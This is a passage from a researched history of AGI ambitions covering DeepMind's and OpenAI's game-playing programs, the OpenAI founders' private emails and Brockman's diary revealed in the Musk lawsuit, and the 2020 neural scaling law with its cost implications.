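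Another group trying to replicate DQN went further and titled its explanation *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (Robohub, 2014). The group's members did not work for DeepMind, so people with no obvious financial stake in the company were also willing to call DQN AGI.

They were wrong by any definition that labs use today. DeepMind had a general method for learning games, but each network it trained could play only one, and Gibney reported that mastering one game made the system no better at tackling the next. DeepMind had therefore met the part of Legg's milestone about playing a wide range of games, but not the part about transfer. Even so, the experiment was good evidence that one method could learn many different tasks, if each had a score and allowed almost unlimited practice.

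### Google buys DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind early in 2014, within two months of the first Atari paper, for a reported £400 million, according to Gibney. Robohub noted that the paper was almost all outsiders knew about the company.

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, explained the attraction a few weeks later in *Where's Google going next?*, an interview at the TED conference (Page, 2014). He played a video of the Atari program and called it one of the most exciting things he had seen in a long time, because "it's one program that can do a lot of different things". He asked the audience to imagine that kind of intelligence working on their schedules. He also said that the program had learned to play all the games in the video at a superhuman level. DeepMind's paper had reported beating a human expert at only three of seven games. Page had already bought DeepMind, so he may have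 been defending the purchase, but the program's generality clearly impressed him.

A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, reports that Elon Musk may have prompted Google's purchase of DeepMind by bragging to Page about his own investment in it. If so, Page first became interested because of Musk's boast, and the Atari games then gave him a reason to be enthusiastic.

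According to the same review, Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis rejected the offer because he thought Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Giving up the extra money is evidence that Hassabis believed in his project. It is weaker evidence than Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement, because Hassabis still became rich and Google could offer him far more computing power than he could have bought himself.

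Once Google owned DeepMind, DeepMind's staff had a reason to connect their work with Google's products. In 2015, Kumaran and Hassabis suggested that technology like DQN might one day let people ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. They presented this as a hope, but DQN could not even have read the request. The programs that later learned to plan such trips used language models.

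### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In Go, two players place stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and counting stones doesn't show who is ahead. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed in 2014 that computers might need another ten years to beat a top professional.

Silver and Hassabis (2016) introduced DeepMind's Go-playing program in *AlphaGo* that January and called games "a great testing ground" for more flexible algorithms. AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. A policy network learned to predict which move a strong player would make, using about 30 million positions from human games. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. A value network learned to estimate who would win from a given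 position.

The search used the policy network to decide which moves deserved attention. AlphaGo simulated thousands of continuations, and at each point it followed the move with the highest total of two terms, which in simplified form were:

Q + c × P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search had already tried it, and c controls how much AlphaGo explored. A move with P = 0.4 starts with a bonus 40 times that of a move with P = 0.01. After 39 tries, its bonus has shrunk to 0.4 ÷ 40 = 0.01, the same as that of the unlikely move if AlphaGo has never tried it. From then on, the simulation results count for more than the policy network's initial probability. To judge each new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game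 out to the end.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that commentators at first thought was a mistake. Its policy network had put the chance of a human choosing that move at one in ten thousand. Lee won the fourth game after he played a move that AlphaGo had not anticipated and it misjudged the position. The match gave anyone who had shared Coulom's estimate good reason to wonder whether other estimates were also too long.

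In a lecture at Oxford a few weeks before the match, Hassabis (2016) described DeepMind as an Apollo programme for AI. Many of the academics in the audience might have found this grandiose, but he had presented the same ambition to investors in 2010.

AlphaZero followed in late 2017 and learned without any human games. It started with the rules and random play, and used a single network to produce both move probabilities and an estimate of the result. It played against itself, using search to choose each move. Because the search looked ahead, its choices were usually better than the network's first guesses, so AlphaZero trained the network to imitate them. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, it tried to reduce this error:

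error = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p

Here z is the actual result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, π is the share of the search devoted to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. The first term grows when the predicted result is further from the actual one, and the second grows when the network's probabilities differ from the search's shares. As the network improved, the search improved too, which gave the network better move choices to train on.

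AlphaZero used the same method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, after about four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Chess programmers complained that the conditions had been unfair to Stockfish, so DeepMind arranged a 1,000-game match on better terms, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

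AlphaZero was more relevant to AGI than another victory at Go would have been, because it learned without examples of human play. A program that learns only by copying people may struggle to get much better than they are. But AlphaZero still needed a separate training run for each game, and DeepMind had given it the exact rules, which let it calculate the position each move would produce. In 2019, MuZero learned its own model of each game instead of being given the rules.

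### OpenAI's games

OpenAI began as a non-profit that depended on donations, and it soon started working on games as well. In April 2016 it released Gym, a free collection of tasks that shared an interface. In each task, a program sent an action and got back an observation and a reward, so researchers could test one learning method on many tasks and compare the results.

That December, OpenAI released the much more ambitious Universe, which let a program use more than a thousand games and websites as a person would, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped to train a single agent that could use its experience of some of these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, a kind of transfer that DQN lacked.

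Universe didn't work. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who worked on agents that use web pages, described the problem in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it doesn't learn. DQN had had the same problem in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. By 2018 OpenAI had abandoned Universe for a collection of older video games.

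OpenAI had more success with Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, each side sees only part of the map, and the benefit of a decision can take many minutes to appear. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a leading professional at a simplified one-on-one version, live on stage at the game's world championship. Musk, then one of OpenAI's main donors, announced that it had beaten the world's best players at something "vastly more complex" than chess and Go. That description fit the full game, but the program could play only the simplified version. Within weeks other players found odd tactics that beat it.

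OpenAI then built OpenAI Five, a team of five programs that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. It lost to two professional teams at the 2018 world championship. On 13 April 2019, after much more training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 7 × 10^22 operations. OpenAI said that the program had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota. When OpenAI then opened the program to the public, it won more than 99% of over 7,000 games. However, OpenAI Five never learned the whole game, because its matches allowed only 17 of the more than 100 characters.

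OpenAI's staff concluded from their work on Dota that they had underestimated the benefits of scale. Like many researchers, they had expected a game that long to need a new kind of algorithm, perhaps one that could break a distant goal into smaller ones. In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that researchers had not given existing algorithms enough credit, at least when run at sufficient scale. Berner and colleagues credit Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with setting the research direction and building an early training system to demonstrate the benefits of large-scale computing.

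Pachocki later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the company's founders, also worked on the project. So several of the people who later decided how much computing power OpenAI should buy had seen more computing power turn a losing team into a winning one. That result gave them a good reason to believe in scale, independent of any financial motive, though the belief also made it more urgent to raise money, a problem the founders were already discussing in private emails.

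### The case against games

Critics can accept all these results and still doubt that they brought AGI much closer. Games are unusually easy for programs to learn in, because a computer can play thousands of them at once, faster than a person could, and losing does no harm. OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of practice at Dota, about 26,000 times as much as a professional who had spent 15,000 hours on the game. A robot or a trainee accountant can't get that much practice in the real world.

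Researchers eventually solved Montezuma's Revenge, but partly by restoring the simulation to earlier points, which can't be done in real life. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* describes a program that began each practice game at a chosen point in a person's successful game. It could start near a reward, learn the last few moves and then work backwards. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a program that repeatedly returned to promising places it had already reached and explored from there. It scored well above the human world record of 1.2 million points.

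Games also have a score, whereas much valuable work has no agreed measure of success. Programs still did badly at games where points were rare. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017), a survey of the field, called this an open challenge and reported that a larger, distributed relative of DQN averaged just 4.2 points at Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* reported a peak of 6,600 for an agent whose designers had to add an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A score can also be wrong. When a record-breaking program passed a million points at Montezuma's Revenge, the counter overflowed and the software recorded a loss of a million points, until the program's developers fixed the bug.

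The lack of transfer is the most serious objection, because transfer is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. DQN carried nothing from one game to the next, and programs struggled even with small changes to games they had already mastered. In 2017 researchers at Vicarious, a rival AI company, found that a well-trained program did much worse at Breakout when they moved the paddle up slightly, a change a person would hardly notice. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 system that succeeded at 57 Atari games. That answered the complaint that some games were too hard, but did not show that a program could apply what it had learned to tasks outside games.

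### Were games a misstep?

Karpathy told Patel that the years of reinforcement learning on games were "a misstep", one that OpenAI had shared. He had always been suspicious of games as a route to AGI because he did not see how they would lead to what he wanted, which was something like an accountant that could work in the real digital world. He thought researchers tried to build complete agents too early. Today's computer-using agents succeed because developers build them on language models, which have already learned a great deal from human writing.

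The fate of Universe supports Karpathy's point about the order of the work, but it is weaker evidence against games themselves, because his own project used web pages and also failed. Labs have since returned to reinforcement learning, which they now use to train language models on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark automatically. Like games, these problems have clear rewards and let a program practise easily, and they suit language models because the models can already read the questions. The people who spent those years on games were developing a useful method, but they first needed programs that could read.

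Hassabis has defended games as a way to develop methods for use elsewhere. In 2015 he and Kumaran hoped that general learning algorithms would lead to discoveries in medicine and genomics. DeepMind later built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, rather than by trial and error. It shows that a team that practised on games could later do important science, but not that the science depended on the games. Google DeepMind still uses games as tests, and in 2025 it helped launch a public arena where language models play chess against each other.

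Silver has made a much larger bet on reinforcement learning. He left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. The amount raised is nearly twice what Google reportedly paid for all of DeepMind, before adjusting for inflation. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, called the company "anti-LLM", meaning opposed to building on large language models. Jenkins-Smalley (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund Backs Ineffable Intelligence*, reported that the British government's Sovereign AI Fund and the state-owned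 British Business Bank also agreed to invest in October.

Silver probably believes in his approach. He published research on temporal difference learning with Sutton in 2009, before DeepMind existed, and has worked on reinforcement learning ever since. The investment shows that wealthy backers find him credible, but it is poor evidence that he is right and Karpathy is wrong. Part of his credibility comes from the old game-playing demonstrations. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) introduced him by AlphaGo, which he had built ten years earlier. Kahn noted that three of Silver's new co-founders had worked with him on AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

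Game-playing programs persuaded researchers and funders in different ways. Researchers could read the papers and rebuild the programs, as Sprague did, and see how well the methods worked and where they failed. OpenAI's engineers changed their minds about scale after watching their own program improve, a change that is hard to dismiss as marketing. Buyers and donors mostly saw the victories, which Page and Musk both later described in stronger terms than the evidence supported. The victories and Google's money also helped DeepMind recruit. Gibney reported that by early 2015 it had grown from 80 researchers to 140, many of them from universities, where doubts about AGI were much more common.

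## What OpenAI's founders wrote in private, 2015–2018

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. He alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. The case made public thousands of pages of internal documents, including Brockman's diary, according to CTech's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial*. Readers can use these documents to compare what the founders said about AGI in private with what they said in public.

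### How the papers came out

OpenAI published the first emails in March 2024 to show that Musk had backed its efforts to raise money. Musk's lawyers put many more into the court record that year, and OpenAI responded with another batch in December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order and marks those OpenAI released. Musk's lawyers obtained the diary through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from it in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial.

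Musk and OpenAI each picked passages that helped their own side. In one filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic, and cited notes of a call in September 2017. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of those notes, in which Musk was asking how to turn the nonprofit into a company that would still be philanthropic in spirit. The most likely form was a "B-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI also reproduced long extracts from Brockman's diary but left out the line in which he wondered how to make a billion dollars.

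The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). So no court has decided whether the founders were honest with Musk. Even a ruling on the merits would have dealt with promises to a donor, not with whether the founders believed they could build AGI.

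### A rival to DeepMind

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google, which owned DeepMind, should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI".

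These emails are consistent with Altman's blog post on machine intelligence from that February. From the first message, before OpenAI had a name, he was also planning how to pay people well for building AGI.

OpenAI's public announcement that December was more modest than Altman's emails, which is the opposite of hype. He and Musk drafted an opening summary that mentioned only "advancing digital intelligence", and in the full text OpenAI wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Brockman had told Musk in November that the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers, and many researchers would have found a promise to build AGI embarrassing.

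The founders were less modest about money, and Musk chose the funding figure they announced for the impression it would make. He told Brockman that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce a commitment of $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI did say in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in its first few years, but most of the money never came. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI counted less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

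The founders were also more candid about openness in private than in public. In January 2016 an acquaintance of Musk's complained that giving away AI research could be dangerous. Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". When a fact-checker from *Wired* asked in March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman proposed to answer that this was best in the short term but might not be later, since some technology could be dangerous. His answer was true but didn't mention recruitment.

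Recruits gave up higher pay to join OpenAI. In February 2016 Brockman listed the salaries he was competing with. Members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups. One of them had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and a candidate who was earning $800,000 there hesitated over the pay cut. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to offer, so accepting its salary was a fairly costly way to show belief in the project. A researcher might also have joined to work with Sutskever or to publish freely, so accepting did not necessarily show belief in AGI.

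That month the founders also disagreed about how close AGI was. Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%, and said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Sutskever was more cautious, writing that nobody could build human-level AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He also wrote that programs were "doing pretty badly with language", and that large computer clusters helped but mattered less than talented people. Sutskever would probably not have answered his main donor's alarm with a list of unsolved problems if he had been shaping his views to please him.

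### Sutskever's forecast and its price

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about how much computing power mattered. He told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within two months. His evidence was the Dota 2 program, which kept improving as OpenAI added computers.

On 12 July he sent Musk and Brockman an email titled "The business of building AGI", which contains the most detailed forecast in *OpenAI Email Archives*. He argued that neural networks, one of the earliest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had only lacked fast enough hardware. Breakthroughs, he said, tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. Hardware therefore limited what they could discover. He expected deep learning hardware to become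 ten times faster every year for four or five years, making it 10,000 times faster after four.

At that point, he wrote, each overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there was a real chance of "waking up to AGI", if someone had the right algorithm. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which put AGI as early as 2023 to 2025. He also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there would be convincing chatbots.

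Sutskever was more or less right about chatbots. His predictions about mathematics and programming were several years too early, and robotics is still not solved. He admitted that OpenAI was missing "several key ideas", including how a system could use what it learned about one thing to learn another, but he assumed that researchers would find these ideas once they had enough hardware, because they had found such ideas before. This assumption is the weak point in his argument, and Armstrong and Sotala had criticised it in other forecasts.

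Sutskever was also asking for money to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He wrote that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, and that finding the funds was the biggest thing outside the founders' control. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI raised more than $10 billion in part of a single funding round.

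The next day Brockman met Musk and described the meeting in a text to Shivon Zilis, Musk's link to OpenAI. According to the text, Musk said that a nonprofit was the right structure early on but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The forecast of AGI within eight years and the plan to set up a company came up within the same two days. The forecast might have been a pretext for the company. But a sincere believer would also have wanted a company if AGI needed billions of dollars of hardware, as Sutskever thought, because a nonprofit living on donations could not pay for that.

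Brockman's own plan from a week later had three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks for the date. The last stage would make little sense for someone who saw AGI only as a way to attract investors, since it would take the project out of private hands.

### Who should control AGI

The founders spent August and September negotiating over this company. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares. Local News Matters, reporting on Brockman's testimony, described a proposal that would have given Musk a bare majority and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis that their one fixed demand was a binding agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change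 quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, in case the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes this phrase from the court papers. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in setting up a company that would let Musk create one. They asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation".

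They also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They wrote that they had not pushed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough, and had not seriously considered what success would mean because doing so had seemed "hubristic".

This confession is some of the best evidence on this question, because it did not help the people who made it. They admitted that money had influenced them and that they had failed to think through their own goal. It suggests that in the summer of 2017 they believed in AGI the way people often believe in something large and distant, planning for it and spending money on it without quite imagining that it would happen. They compared themselves to AI experts who ignore safety because they "don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

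The quarrel over control is also some evidence of what the founders believed. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a guarantee that power would be shared after two or three years, whatever happened to any of them, and their stated reason was what one person might do with AGI. Control of a promising technology company is worth fighting over even if AGI never arrives, but that particular demand is hard to explain if none of them expected to build it.

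Altman similarly told the jury that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to control of the company if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A defendant's memory of a nine-year-old conversation is weaker evidence than an email from the time, but Altman's account is consistent with the emails.

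Musk ended the negotiations within ten minutes of receiving the email. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he would be "a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two days after the email, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with it too.

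### Brockman's diary

During the negotiations, Brockman privately weighed what each option would do for him. He wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) dates the passage to September 2017, and Local News Matters dates it to August. He also wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Musk's lawyers used these lines to argue that Brockman had acted out of self-interest.

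If the September date is right, Brockman asked himself how to make a billion dollars in the same month that he and Sutskever told Musk they would happily give up their equity to work with him. The confession in "Honest Thoughts" suggests that he wanted the money and was uncomfortable about it, though he may instead have changed his mind within the month or exaggerated to Musk.

On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He then worried about what to tell Musk, who wanted them to commit to the nonprofit. He decided he could not say they were committed, because if they became a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest about still wanting a company without him. He also thought it would be "morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it.

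Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Musk's lawyer calling this evidence of "knowingly false assurances". OpenAI replied that Brockman and Sutskever had not lied to Musk because they had never accepted his terms, and that he knew what they preferred. But Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman had just assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman seems to have been trying to avoid a direct lie while knowingly leaving Musk with a misleading impression. The following January he told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, without mentioning that he had preferred a company twelve weeks earlier.

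Brockman testified that the diary was a stream of consciousness and not a straightforward log of what he did or felt, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026). That is a reasonable defence of any one sentence, since people use diaries to try out thoughts they later reject. It applies less well to what he wrote about the billion dollars, because his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

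He could have wanted to be rich and still believed in AGI, because if he thought OpenAI would build it, he had good reason to expect the company's shares to be valuable. But the diary shows that by the autumn of 2017 he had a strong financial reason to believe in AGI and was aware of it. Deceit therefore looks unlikely, though motivated reasoning is quite possible in anything he concluded after that summer.

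In the November entry, Brockman also put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at $150 million at most. He noted that more money would not make it move any faster then, and that the billions would be needed later. He guessed that OpenAI would be in a "totally diff world" after it had shown off its robot hand and won at Dota with full teams. So he was counting on demonstrations to persuade donors, much as the Atari program had impressed Larry Page.

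Musk told him it would not work. By Brockman's account, Musk said that he had courted Bill Gates, who had not even visited the office, and that a figure of $10 billion would scare donors away. Zilis had said that Musk would not risk his own money because he would not give up on Mars. In the next line of the diary, Brockman, or possibly Zilis, asks why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything". Whoever asked was judging Musk's sincerity by whether he would put money behind his belief. That is a natural test but a harsh one, because Musk had already given tens of millions of dollars, and he could have believed in AGI and still doubted that OpenAI was the place to spend the rest.

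### Hedley's proposal

Other people at OpenAI worried more that there would be a race to build AGI than that OpenAI would lose it. Dario Amodei, who led the company's safety work, said in a July 2017 podcast interview quoted by Alexander that the safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. OpenAI had 55 staff that month, so the three would make up about one in twenty. Amodei hoped that labs that took the danger of AGI seriously could persuade others to cooperate.

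That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. According to an April 2026 article in the *New Yorker*, Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race. He suggested that OpenAI might form a coalition of AI labs, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

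This is only Hedley's memory of a meeting about nine years earlier, and he had lost the argument. But it does sound like Brockman's diary. It sounds less like the email Brockman sent Musk on 31 January 2018, in which he wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. Musk was a donor who had long warned about AI, so Brockman had a reason to stress safety to him. If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman's emphasis changed with his audience.

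Even so, in both versions Brockman assumed there was something to win. Hedley's story casts doubt on how much he cared about safety, but not on whether he expected AGI.

### Musk's doubts and departure

In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, in which a company sells digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says Musk agreed at first. Members of the safety team objected, and on 31 January Musk wrote that he would not support the offering because OpenAI would lose its credibility.

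Musk had just received a chart from Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Musk's car company, Tesla. It showed that Google had far more papers than anyone else at a leading research conference. Musk concluded that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy thought that computing power would be necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", and that OpenAI's best hope of paying for it was to attach itself to Tesla. Musk agreed, and left the board that February. In December he wrote that without a dramatic change, the probability that OpenAI would matter beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions a year immediately "or forget it".

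Musk doubted OpenAI's chances but not AGI itself. His pessimism also served his interests, because it supported his proposal to bring OpenAI under a company he ran.

Brockman's reply on 31 January comes closest to describing AGI as a sales pitch. He reported that he and Sutskever were "able to convince reputable people that AGI can really happen" within ten years, that some of those people wanted to donate, and that there was a "very large appetite" for investing. So he knew by then that the forecast helped to raise money. Either a cynic or a believer pleased that others agreed could have written this. He also wrote only that AGI *can* happen in that time, which is a weaker claim than saying it will.

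Some investors may not have cared much about the forecast. In March Zilis told Musk that four or five large corporations were interested in an arrangement that would cap their return at 50 times their investment if OpenAI ever reached a "money-making AGI". They were apparently willing to invest just to get access to its work. OpenAI adopted a similar structure in 2019.

### Forecasts and their audiences

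In April 2018 Altman told Zilis that the Dota program was improving sharply, and she told Musk that this was apparently making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Musk heard this third-hand, but the staff were reacting to their own results, and their worry is how one would expect sincere people to respond to new evidence.

OpenAI's employees also voted each year on when AGI would arrive. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that they mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond and that their estimates varied widely. Half of them thought AGI was likely within 15 years. The result can be set beside what the founders wrote to one another:

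| Date | Who made the forecast | Forecast | What they wanted from the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Musk, to the other founders | DeepMind's chance of AGI will probably pass 10% in 2–3 years | More urgency in hiring |
| July 2017 | Sutskever, to Musk and Brockman | AGI possible in about 6–8 years | More chips and more funding |
| January 2018 | Brockman, to Musk | AGI can happen within 10 years | Musk's support for expanding OpenAI |
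| About 2020 | OpenAI's staff, to one another | Half think AGI is likely within 15 years | Nothing obvious |

The staff, who had the least to gain from persuading anyone, gave the longest forecast. This could mean that the founders shortened their timelines when they wanted something. But the founders were mostly describing when AGI was possible and the staff when it was likely, which is a later date for anyone who is uncertain. Founders also tend to be more optimistic than the people they hire. In the vote, about half the staff expected AGI well within their own careers, so it was not a story told only to outsiders.

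In the emails and diary passages that the two sides fought over, no founder admits to thinking that AGI is a fantasy. This is some evidence that they were sincere, because the same documents revealed other things the founders were hiding, such as Brockman's wish for a company without Musk. If founders who were faking their belief had a 30% chance of writing something that revealed this and later came out in court, then finding nothing multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, which raises a 50% probability to 59%. The 30% may be too high, because Musk's lawyers were looking for broken promises about a nonprofit, and Musk, who by then owned a rival lab, had no interest in arguing that AGI was a fiction.

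The forecasts that the founders did write down are stronger evidence, especially Altman's first email and Sutskever's list of missing ideas. Altman wrote the email before OpenAI existed, and in the list Sutskever told his main donor that AGI was further off than the donor feared.

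## The scaling hypothesis and the need for capital, 2019–2022

The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger models trained with more data and computing power will keep gaining general ability. OpenAI's founders moved towards it in 2017, when their Dota program kept improving as they added machines. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever testified in 2026 that the program's win in August 2017 brought the "realization" that OpenAI would "need a big computer", one comparable to the human brain. In January 2020, OpenAI's researchers expressed a narrower version of this belief as an equation.

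### The scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers scored each model by its loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 3.0 is equivalent to guessing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.7 to guessing among about 15.

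The loss fell smoothly as compute grew, and it followed a power law:

L = (K ÷ C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and K is a constant fitted to the experimental results. The law assumes enough data and the best model size for the available compute. It held as compute varied by a factor of about 100 million.

The exponent, 0.050, is very small, so each improvement is expensive. Rearranging the equation gives the extra compute that a lower loss requires:

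new compute ÷ old compute = (old loss ÷ new loss)^20

To cut the loss by 10%, a lab needs (1 ÷ 0.9)^20, or about 8.2 times as much compute. To halve it, the lab needs 2^20, or about a million times as much. If a first training run costs $1 million and the price of compute stays the same, repeated cuts of 10% cost:

| Cuts of 10% | Loss compared with the first model | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
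| 0 | 100% | $1 million |
| 1 | 90% | $8.2 million |
| 2 | 81% | $68 million |
| 3 | 73% | $556 million |
| 4 | 66% | $4.6 billion |

Better chips and algorithms have since made each step cheaper, but a lab that wants to stay on this curve will soon need more money than most donors have.

The law does not predict what a model with a given loss can do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would translate into better results on useful tasks, and suggested that smooth progress might hide sudden changes in ability. The equation also has no point at which a model becomes AGI. To conclude from the law that AGI is achievable, one also has to believe that a low enough loss brings general intelligence and that someone can afford to reach that loss.

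The curve also has to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore includes a minimum loss and treats scaling laws as local fits to data, not universal theorems. Kaplan and colleagues had found that their own equations conflicted at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. At that point, one equation predicted a loss below the minimum that another gave for the amount of training data. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but OpenAI used more than a third of that much compute on GPT-3 later the same year.

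GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", and its loss was close to the trend the paper had found. OpenAI's researchers had made a numerical prediction that held up within months, which few people forecasting AGI had done. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that the paper had recommended too little training data for a given model size, but more compute still lowered the loss.

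### Why a believer has to raise money

OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. That was about 73 times the $137 million it had raised in cash donations. OpenAI published this account while arguing for a more conventional company structure, which gave it a reason to stress its need for capital. But the figure agrees with Sutskever's private estimate in 2017 that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

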